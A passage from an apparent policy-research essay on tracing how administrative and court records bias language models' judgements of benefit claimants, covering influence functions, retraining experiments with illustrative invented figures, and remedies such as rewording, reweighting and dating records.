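A judgement that first appears after fine-tuning may also not come from the fine-tuning data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, only on coding problems. The model still began giving more liberal answers to political questions and presenting both sides of an argument. Rosser and Lee suspect that it had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant persona, which almost any assistant-style training would bring out.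 If an agency's model becomes harsher after fine-tuning on case files, the files may have taught it to be harsh or brought out a harshness it already had.

### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor can choose between four methods. This table runs from the cheapest and weakest to the most expensive and strongest:

| Method | What a positive result shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | The assumption was in the training text | A searchable copy of the corpus |
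| Data attribution | Some documents probably pushed the model towards the answer | Calculations on the model's weights for every document scored |
| Continued training on the records | Adding the records to an existing model changes its judgement | Several moderately long training runs |
| Full ablation | A model trained from scratch judges differently without the records | Several complete training runs |

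Suppose, using invented figures, that a search finds "failed to attend" in 40,000 documents, and that a sanction follows the phrase 80 per cent of the time in benefits decisions and 35 per cent of the time in news and forum posts. The records are then a plausible source of the model's harshness. If the two percentages were equal, there would be less reason to single out the records.

Search works best for distinctive words. "The claimant offered no good reason" and "he couldn't be bothered" express similar attitudes but have no words in common, so a search for one will miss the other.

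### How influence functions work

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Doing this for each of a million documents would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate these effects from a single trained model.

Let f be the behaviour to explain, such as the log-probability that the model recommends a sanction for a particular file. Let θ be the model's weights and L(z, θ) its error in predicting training document z. The influence of the document is

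I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

With this choice of sign, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, a positive score predicts that giving the document slightly more weight in training would increase f. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the training gradient. It gives the direction in which the error on the document rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
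- H⁻¹ is the inverse curvature. H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their current values. Where it rises sharply, the other documents hold a weight in place, so one document can hardly move it.
- ∇f(θ) is the test gradient. It gives the change in the model's tendency to recommend a sanction as each weight moves.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and a tribunal decision pushes the first up by 3 and the second down by 1. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the actual movements are +0.3 and −1. If f rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, the influence is

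2 × 0.3 − 1 × 1 = −0.4.

The decision therefore makes a sanction slightly less likely. An auditor who ignored the curvature would get 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and wrongly conclude that the decision makes a sanction more likely.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can calculate it in full. Some methods leave H out. Others, such as EK-FAC, use a simplified version of it for each layer of the network.

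*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) says the formula also rests on assumptions that language models usually violate. One is that training has reached a point where any change to the weights would increase the error, but developers normally stop training before that point.

Each influence score also covers only one document. If a corpus contains 40,000 near-identical eviction judgments, removing one will change almost nothing, though removing all of them might change a lot. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study that trained 270 small models with different groups of text removed, warns that influence scores may miss this kind of redundancy. Its retraining tests also do not establish that the scores predict how much removing text will change a model.

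### How reliable attribution is

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that several factors significantly limit the use of influence functions. Studies from 2026 show more clearly where they fail.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus. They trained versions with and without certain facts or grammatical features in the data, so they knew which text had taught the model each one. They then checked whether influence functions could find that text. On average, the top-ranked documents were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or feature itself. If housing court opinions rank highest for a harsh answer about a tenant, an auditor still has to check whether those opinions blame tenants.

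The result of a trace also depends on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods belong to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as judged by a separate model, and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only when one method was based on shared words and the other on similarity of meaning. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, so an auditor should choose the methods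 before seeing any results and use at least two families.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some methods for tracing a model's answer to its training documents also do worse when many documents state the same fact. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so it could have learned the answers only from their documents. When one document stated each fact, TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test questions reduced TRAK's rate to almost zero. A simple word search did well throughout, because the invented facts had distinctive names.

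Part of the explanation is that standard methods average over every word in a document, which buries the few words that matter. The usual measure of error also gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct word,

∇L = (1 − p) × ∇L_odds,

where L_odds is an alternative measure based on the odds of that word. If a standard letter always says "failed to attend" and the model predicts "failed" with 99 per cent probability, the usual gradient for that word is only a hundredth of the alternative. Administrative records are likely to suffer badly from both problems, because offices reuse the same paragraphs thousands of times and most of their files look alike.

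Yu and colleagues switched to the odds-based measure and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. As a result, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The tests covered facts with one-word answers, though, and judgements may be harder to trace.

### When removing the top documents changes little

Attribution would be most useful if removing the highest-scoring documents removed the behaviour. Rosser and Lee tested this on seven behaviours of the fine-tuned OLMo 3, including its liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples by several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings",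 yet the model trained without the top 10 per cent used such phrases just as often. The main exception was refusing harmful requests, which the model did less often after filtering.

The same methods did better when the cause was narrow and known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which made the model give harmful answers 18.7 per cent of the time. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained:

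| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Chosen at random | 13.9% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 12.2% |
| Chosen by a language model that read each example | 0.0% |

An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own files is closer to this situation, and attribution may help it find the files responsible for a judgement. A general attitude to claimants that a model absorbed from trillions of tokens is probably more like the liberal lean. EK-FAC's poor result also suggests that reading the examples can work better than a complex calculation when the problem is visible in the text. But reading documents is not enough, because data can pass a content screen and still shift a model's judgements.

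Whole documents may be too large a unit for tracing a judgement. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt by other researchers to trace a small model's toxic language to its training documents. Removing the top-ranked 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of them reduced it by 33 per cent but damaged the model's general language ability. The researchers then targeted small clusters of words inside the documents during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. A long court judgment may likewise contain only one sentence that blames the tenant.

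Luo and colleagues found that changing what influential examples say can have a much larger effect than removing them. They used influence functions to select 2.5 per cent of a model's fine-tuning examples, then removed them, doubled their weight or rewrote the responses. On one safety test, where a higher score means the model more reliably refuses harmful requests, the results were:

| Change to the examples | Examples that supposedly helped refusal most | Random examples |
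|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Removed | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to comply with the request | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Removing the examples that influence functions selected had even less effect than removing random ones, but rewriting them had a much larger effect than rewriting random ones. The influence functions had therefore found examples that mattered, though the removal test alone would not have shown this. An auditor who relies only on removal could wrongly rule out records that are partly responsible for a judgement. Attribution scores are better used to choose which records to test than to decide which ones are responsible.

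### Tracing a trait instead of one answer

Ordinary influence functions explain one particular output, so their results can reflect its incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training text about legal terms and tax relief, which had little to do with the violence.

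Concept Influence traces a trait instead. It keeps the influence formula but replaces f with the strength of the trait inside the model:

f_v(θ) = v · a(x, θ).

Here a(x, θ) is the model's internal activity while it processes text x, and v is a direction in that activity corresponding to the trait. To trace blame, an auditor could find v by comparing passages that blame claimants with neutral accounts of the same events, much as researchers did for moral concepts such as care and authority. The scores then estimate how much each training document strengthens the model's tendency to blame claimants, whatever words the model uses.

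For the revenge answer, this method pointed to training text about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice, and removed the examples that each method ranked highest. Filtering with Concept Influence reduced the models' harmful traits more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did.

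It takes just as long, at about 20 minutes per 1,000 examples in testing. A faster version, which only measures how strongly each document activates the trait, took 57 seconds. This version worked well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when they did not, as with a dataset of wrong answers to maths problems.

These results come from fine-tuning models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and nobody has shown that the method works on a pretraining corpus. The method also depends on finding the right direction. If all the blaming passages came from tribunals and all the neutral ones from charities, v might represent legal prose instead of blame. A better measure of the trait will not help much if the trait comes from the whole corpus rather than a few documents.

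### Training with and without the records

Training experiments avoid most of these problems because they measure the effect instead of estimating it. In a continued-training experiment, the auditor takes a version of the model saved before it saw the records, trains one copy with them and another without them, and gives both the same paired test. The auditor does not need the original corpus. However, text seen at the end of training may have a larger effect than the same text spread throughout it, so the result may not match the records' effect on the original model.

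Full ablation solves this by training both models from scratch, but this usually takes too much compute for a large model. Unlearning takes less compute, but Matlin and colleagues warn that behaviour it suppresses can come back after training on unrelated facts. A change after unlearning is therefore weaker evidence than a change after retraining.

An auditor may also want to know which training stage a judgement comes from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision because of how the options are worded. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. An agency could run a similar test by fine-tuning two different base models on its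 case files. If only one became harsh, the files alone could not explain the harshness.

### A four-arm experiment

Comparing models with and without the records still leaves two questions open. The records add formal prose as well as judgements about claimants, and any effect could come from their wording or from the decisions they report. Four versions of the training data, or arms, can separate these. In this invented example, the gap is how much more often the model recommends a sanction when a file says "failed to attend" than when it says "could not attend":

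| Training data | Gap on the paired test |
|---|---|
| Base corpus only | 4 points |
| Base corpus and benefits records | 13 points |
| Base corpus and the same records, reworded neutrally | 6 points |
| Base corpus and an equal amount of other formal text | 5 points |

Adding the records raised the gap by 9 points. One of those points could come from formal prose in general, because the other formal text raised the gap from 4 to 5. The records therefore account for 8 points beyond the other text, which divide into

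13 − 5 = (13 − 6) + (6 − 5) = 7 + 1.

The wording accounts for 7 points, because the gap fell from 13 to 6 when only the wording changed. The remaining point could come from what the records report, such as how often an absence led to a sanction. If the gap had only fallen to 12, most of the effect would come from the content, and changing the clerks' language would do little.

The other formal text should not judge individuals, so building regulations would be better than school disciplinary reports. Models in all four arms should train on the same number of tokens, so the base corpus arm needs more ordinary text. They should also receive the same post-training, with a paired test before and after, because post-training could shrink or widen the gap.

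The rewording needs the most care. "Failed to attend" can become "did not attend", but the dates, reasons and decisions must stay the same, and someone should check a sample against the originals. If a language model does the rewording, its style becomes another difference between the arms. One solution is to have the same model paraphrase the original records, keeping their judgemental words, and to use those paraphrases in the records arm.

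Luo and colleagues' results suggest that changing the content of training examples can have large effects, which is a good reason to include a reworded arm. But when Rosser and Lee removed all the bold formatting from their training documents, their model used bold just as often as before. If training on the records mainly brings out a habit the model already had, the reworded records could produce nearly the same gap as the originals. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the decisions in the records caused the gap, unless the other formal text had widened it by a similar amount.

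### Why one run per arm is not enough

Two models trained on identical data can behave differently, because training involves random choices such as the order of the documents. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the seed, the number that determines these choices. The results varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bars indicate. Those error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, so a random difference between two runs can look like an effect of the data.

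If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of s points, and each arm has n runs, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

s × √(2 / n).

Suppose s is 4 points. With one run per arm, the standard error is 5.7 points and the 95 per cent interval extends about 11 points either way, so the 8-point effect of the records could easily be chance. With eight runs per arm, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either way, and both the 8-point effect and the 7-point effect of wording could be distinguished from chance. Confirming the 1-point differences would take more than 120 runs per arm.

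Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that some training examples change the range of results across runs without necessarily changing the average. An agency uses only one trained model, so if the records make the model very harsh in one run out of eight, the auditor should report that as well as the average gap.

Auditors can usually afford to run such experiments only on small models, and the evidence on whether the results carry over to larger ones is mixed. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influences models consistently across scale. In the toxicity study that Matlin and colleagues discuss, the researchers used a model of 160 million weights to choose which words to suppress, and the same choices worked on models of up to 1 billion weights.

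*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), however, found different patterns in models of 160 million and 410 million weights. Among the examples that contributed least to training, the share of scientific and technical text tended to grow over time in the smaller models but shrink in the larger ones. One of the larger models also trained badly and behaved unlike the others, which is another reason to do several runs.

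None of this work measured value judgements. A small model may also show no gap because it cannot follow a long case file. An auditor should therefore run the experiment at two or three model sizes and check that the models respond to facts that ought to matter, such as a hospital admission. If the effect of the records grows steadily with model size, it is more likely to exist in a frontier model than if it shrinks or changes direction.

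### What an outside auditor can do

An auditor who has neither the training data nor the weights can run paired tests and check whether the model can complete distinctive passages from the records. Majithia and Simperl wrote some of their prompts to look like spreadsheet rows and included figures from earlier years to encourage recall. They warn that chatbots may decline to give a figure they could reproduce because post-training made them cautious, so a refusal is not evidence that the data were missing from the training data.

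If an agency has fine-tuned a supplier's model, the auditor can test the original and fine-tuned versions. A gap that rises from 4 points in the original to 13 in the fine-tuned version would point to the fine-tuning as the cause, though not necessarily to the records used in it. An auditor can also run the four-arm experiment on an open model with public records of the same kind. That would show that such records can produce the judgement, but not that they did so in the closed model.

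Stronger evidence requires help from the developer. The least intrusive kind is a search tool that shows how often a phrase appears in each source, with short passages around it. Attribution by gradients requires both the weights and the training documents. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can do the calculations for models with up to 110 billion weights on four high-end graphics chips, but each speed test scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens. The pretraining data for the largest K2-Horizon model is about 58 million times as large, so an auditor would need to choose a sample of records and comparison texts.

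Some attribution methods follow the whole training run instead of examining only the finished model, so they also require the developer's training log. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that these methods usually assume a simpler training algorithm than developers use. When they corrected this for GPT-2, an early language model, the correlation between the estimated and true effects of removing a training example rose from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test. An auditor therefore needs to know which algorithm, settings and data order the developer used.

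Continued training would require the developer to supply computing time and a version of the model from before it was trained on the records. Full ablation would also require the entire corpus and the training procedure, so in practice the developer would probably have to run it.

Developers may refuse to hand over weights or confidential records, but they could run the auditor's code themselves and return only the results. The auditor would then need to check that they had run it properly. For example, the auditor could write documents with invented facts and a known bias, then have the developer fine-tune a copy of the model on them and mix them into the text to be scored. If the analysis does not find these documents, its failure to find records responsible for a judgement is only weak evidence that there are none.

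## Deciding whether to keep, rewrite or remove the records

A developer with evidence that benefits records made a model harsher towards claimants still has to decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove the records. Removing them might also remove what the model knows about appealing a sanction. The developer also has to consider whether such records belong in training data at all.

### The case for training on records

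People who write little online still appear in official records. A man who has never posted anything may have a pension file and an eviction judgment, and a model trained only on what people choose to publish would learn about his situation from other people's opinions. Records also show consequences that opinions about eviction on a forum don't, such as whether a family lost its home.

Courts and tribunals have to give reasons, and a model can learn from those reasons which excuses for a missed appointment the law accepts. Majithia and Simperl's unlearning tests suggest that models also learn obscure rules from official text.

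A model does not need to learn every fact in training, though, because it can look some of them up. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested chatbots on questions with exact answers in two US government datasets. ChatGPT and Gemini got 2.1 per cent of the local health figures right and none of the federal spending figures. A live connection to the databases raised models' accuracy from 18 to 95 per cent. USAFacts' *AI-ready data* recommends that AI systems fetch current figures instead of relying on ones they learned earlier.

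These tests covered numbers. A model that looks up the rule on missed appointments still has to decide whether a cancelled bus is a good excuse, so live connections replace tables better than they replace reasoned decisions.

### Learning what to filter from the law

Developers mostly invent their own rules for which private and offensive material to remove. Henderson and colleagues argue that developers should learn from courts and legislatures, which have debated the same problem in public for much longer. Nearly all the jurisdictions they compared protect the identities of minors, and none normally allows courts to publish dates of birth or bank account numbers. They suggest that developers treat American court rules, which favour openness, as the minimum for what to remove.

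Henderson and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn such rules from the documents. The US Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions with the applicant's full name and others with initials. The researchers hid the words that referred to the applicant and trained a small language model to predict, from one paragraph, which form the board had used. The model achieved an F1 score of about 80 per cent.

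They then added a sentence to short biographies from another dataset. The model became more likely to recommend initials if the sentence said that the person had sought asylum or suffered torture, and less likely if it said that the person had committed a crime. Federal regulations make a similar distinction, restricting disclosure about asylum claims but allowing it in criminal proceedings.

A second test used about 500 paragraphs in which American courts had called someone "Jane Doe" to protect her identity. A model trained on the Pile of Law favoured "Jane Doe" over random names more strongly than a standard model did. It also slightly overused the name in ordinary biographies, but this overuse did not account for the whole difference between the models.

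This is good evidence that legal records contain privacy rules a model can learn, but not that the rules are right. German courts leave out names that American courts print. Even within the US government, about 26 per cent of the Labor Department's decisions on injured workers name a doctor, compared with 0.36 per cent of decisions on veterans' benefits. Henderson and colleagues do not claim that legal rules are the best possible.

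The immigration experiment also supports the other side of the argument. The model learned a public body's judgement about who deserves protection, even though no one stated the rule, and a model could learn an unfair judgement the same way.

### The case against

An official category already affects what someone receives from the office that uses it. If a model applies the same category when it advises employers, landlords and other offices, the category can affect their decisions too. Someone who wins an appeal against the first office's decision may never learn that the category also affected the others.

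People also had little choice about being recorded. A taxpayer has to file a return, and a parent under investigation can hardly refuse to speak to a caseworker. Courts publish judgments partly so that citizens can check how judges use their power. That is a good reason for a defendant to accept publicity, but it doesn't obviously justify using the judgment to train a commercial product.

Finally, a model trained on past decisions learns to predict similar ones. If courts evicted nearly every tenant who missed a hearing, the model will predict eviction as the most likely outcome of the next such case, and it may continue to do so after the law changes.

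Some of this disagreement is about facts that experiments could establish, such as how much administrative records change a frontier model's judgements and how much worse its answers about rights would be without them. If the records had no effect on judgements, the worry about past injustice would be much weaker.

The objection about consent would remain, because it concerns what a government may do with information it compelled people to give. Someone who believes court records belong to the public could accept some bias in exchange for a model with legal knowledge, and experiments can't settle which of these values should take priority.

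The case for training is strongest for published decisions that give reasons and weakest for confidential case notes, because the people described in those notes have the most to lose and readers cannot check what the model learned from them.

### Leaving out a source

Removing a source is simple, but it can leave a model worse at handling the problem the source contained. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights on differently prepared web text. All versions then had safety training, followed by training on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The version trained on all the text complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 43.8 per cent for the version trained on only the safest text, perhaps because the latter had never learned to recognise unsafe material.

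In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the training text of models with 1 billion weights. The models produced more toxic text but recognised toxicity better, and up to a point they were easier to correct afterwards. Both studies concern abuse and dangerous requests, so they only suggest that a model trained without discriminatory records might be worse at recognising discrimination.

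Filtering individual documents has other side effects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one of four common filters had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8 per cent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Human annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the flagged text, though there were only two annotators and the sample overrepresented disputed cases.

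The effect depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that the same word list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Two filters meant to select high-quality text removed more mentions of men.

Court opinions are especially hard to filter because judges quote what they condemn. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the US Supreme Court quoted Virginia's ban on interracial marriage before striking it down. Henderson and colleagues ran the quotation through four toxicity filters, which scored it from 0.52 to 0.94, where 1 is certainly toxic. A sentence from *Dred Scott* (1857), which denied citizenship to Black Americans descended from slaves, scored between 0.26 and 0.54, so a filter could delete *Loving* and keep *Dred Scott*.

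When records are rewritten or removed, the typical failure is that the model can no longer report that a discriminatory law existed. If a Black farmhand's granddaughter asked why he had no Social Security record in 1938, the model might suggest a clerical error, even though the law had excluded him.

### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps a source but changes how often it appears in training. The choice of sources can affect whose positions a model adopts. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes training copies of one model on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia. The Wikipedia copy adopted left-wing users' positions more readily than right-wing users', by 13.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared in the Grokipedia copy.

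Adding other text weakens a leaning but may not remove it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on 200 left-leaning examples about economics also shifted its answers on subjects such as criminal justice and education. Mixing in 200 neutral examples about programming and everyday tasks roughly halved the shift.

Giving records less weight leaves the model knowing less about rare rules. When the change fails, it typically does so in an office whose prompts look like court files, where the model may still rely on court opinions, even though the change works in casual conversation.

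A developer training a model to predict an outcome may do better to change the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced cost with illness.

### Adding dates and status labels

Ordinary pretraining mixes text from all periods. *TiMoE* (2025) points out that this makes it hard for a model to distinguish what used to be true from what is true now. Developers could label each document with a date and a status such as "overruled" or "repealed".

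Old laws need to stay available because they still apply to some cases. In one German example, a policeman orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful at the time, but would have been lawful after the law changed that August. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, asked models 113 questions of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 35 per cent of the questions from memory, 64 per cent with a web search and 81 per cent when software gave it only the laws in force on the relevant date.

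Even a model that can date a law correctly may apply the wrong version. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases from before and after a new legal code. The models nearly always identified which version of the law a provision came from. But they scored above 70 per cent on cases under the new law and below 25 per cent on cases under the old one, mostly because they applied the new code to both. A hint about how laws apply over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old cases from about 13 to 50 per cent.

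Both studies added dates or hints when the model was in use, so they are only indirect evidence for adding labels in training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that labelling documents by source or topic makes pretraining more efficient. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in tests with artificial languages that such labels can make a model worse at interpreting short prompts. A claimant who types one line without a date might therefore get a worse answer.

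Someone also has to write the labels and keep them current. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models US Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier cases each opinion overruled. GPT-5 answered correctly for 82 per cent of the opinions since 1954 but 35 per cent of those before 1882. Newer models probably do better, but a lawyer should check a sample of the labels on older rulings. Countries differ on which rulings bind other courts, and according to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), how to represent a ruling's effect on the law is an open problem.

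Labels typically fail when they are mistaken for approval. A correct label would mark *McCleskey v. Kemp* as valid federal law but would not show whether the court was right to dismiss statistical evidence of racial bias.

### Rewording

Rewording is meant to keep the facts but change the judgement. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, rewriting influential examples changed a model far more than deleting them did. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite unsafe web text in an educational style. A model trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8 per cent of harmful requests, and adding the rewritten text lowered this to 33.6 per cent. Adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate to 20.0 per cent.

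One published example shows the danger of losing facts when a record is rewritten. The original web page is about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It mentions that the victims were Black and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child that "some people in our country did very hurtful things to others". The parent mentions racism, but the published excerpt leaves out the date, the town and the victims' race.

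When rewriting fails, it typically produces a polite record that no longer shows who did what to whom. Changing "the officer wrongly cut off her benefit" to "her benefit ended" omits the officer and the error, which protects the office rather than the claimant. Developers should check names, dates, reasons and outcomes against the originals, although this takes staff time. They should also keep the originals for anyone who needs to know how officials wrote.

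### Adding the subjects' own accounts

A developer could supplement the records with claimants' letters, appeal statements and testimony given to inquiries such as the Robodebt Royal Commission. These can supply a reason the clerk left out, such as a hospital stay. No published study appears to have tested whether adding such accounts changes how a model judges claimants.

Collecting personal accounts requires permission and care, since people would be describing painful events to a company they may not trust. The accounts would also come disproportionately from people with the time and confidence to write.

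When adding people's own accounts to the training data fails, it is usually because there are too few of them. A thousand accounts by veterans would have little effect alongside the Pile of Law's 840,000 decisions on veterans' appeals unless the developer repeated each account hundreds of times, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise someone's private story.

### Correcting the behaviour in post-training

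Post-training costs relatively little and does not require the original corpus, but it may suppress a bias only where testers look for it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Post-training cut biased answers from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent when the researchers asked directly whether the model agreed with racial stereotypes, but raised them from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent when they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

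Tests on a smaller version suggested that the post-trained model was treating "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racial bias did not take effect. Making the model represent the words as races reduced biased answers from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The matching task exaggerates the practical danger, because work with case files rarely involves pairing colours with objects. With names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained 70B model gave biased answers 38.5 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

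The model typically fails by rejecting prejudice when asked about it but applying it when the cue is indirect, which is still a serious problem for an agency. Values from pretraining can also survive later training, so the agency should repeat its paired tests after the correction and after any further training.

### Who sets the standard

Each of these remedies needs a standard for fair wording or a fair mix of sources, and no neutral set of categories can supply one, so the developer chooses it by default. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) makes non-binding recommendations that developers state the values behind their filtering, work with affected communities, let people request removal and avoid collecting highly sensitive data such as health information.

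The agency understands its own forms better than any developer does. Mendoza and colleagues argue that federal agencies should control how AI systems connect to their data. But an agency that decides whether its own records are fair is judging its own conduct. A legislature has more authority, especially over information that people had to provide, but it may have caused the unfairness itself, as Congress did with the Social Security Act of 1935.

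Indigenous peoples have gone furthest in claiming this authority for the people recorded. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Canada's Indian Register shows why control matters. It lists the people the government recognises as "status Indians", and until 1985 a woman lost that status if she married a man without it. The research institute ICES now links the register to health records for research that First Nations oversee, under an agreement with the Chiefs of Ontario, who represent First Nations in the province.

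This works best for groups with a recognised body to speak for them, which most benefit claimants lack. Claimants in Amsterdam do have a council, but it could only advise, so the city could run its Smart Check pilot without the council's agreement.

Public deliberation can help where no such body exists. In a study published in 2020 by Elizabeth Ford and colleagues, 18 members of the British public spent three days considering whether researchers should have access to the free text in medical records. The participants supported sharing medical data but were more cautious about free text than about coded data. They wanted patients to know how researchers used their data and to have a clear way to opt out. Eighteen people cannot consent for everyone else, and they were considering research for public benefit, not commercial AI. Still, their distinction between coded data and free text would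 be a sensible starting point for a policy on training.

It would be reasonable for the legislature to decide which compelled records anyone may use, while groups with a recognised body keep a right to refuse. The agency would document its categories, and the developer would test the model and take responsibility for the results.

### A decision record

A team should write down each decision so that a later team can challenge it. USAFacts recommends that agencies publish "data cards" stating a dataset's origin, known biases and intended uses, which would help with the first two entries below. If there is no evidence of cause, the record should say so, and the team should prefer an action it can reverse. This example uses the invented results of the four-arm experiment:

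| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Published benefits appeal decisions, 2010 to 2020; no confidential files |
| Assumption | "Failed to attend" makes a missed appointment the claimant's fault |
| Test result | The model recommends a sanction 13 points more often for "failed to attend" than for "could not attend" |
| Evidence of cause | The gap is 6 points with neutrally reworded records and 5 points with other formal text; eight runs per arm, small models only |
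| Action | Train on the reworded decisions, keep the dated originals for reference, and repeat the paired test on the full-size model before release |
| Person responsible | The head of training data, by name, who must reopen the decision if the repeated test shows a gap above 6 points or the benefit rules change |
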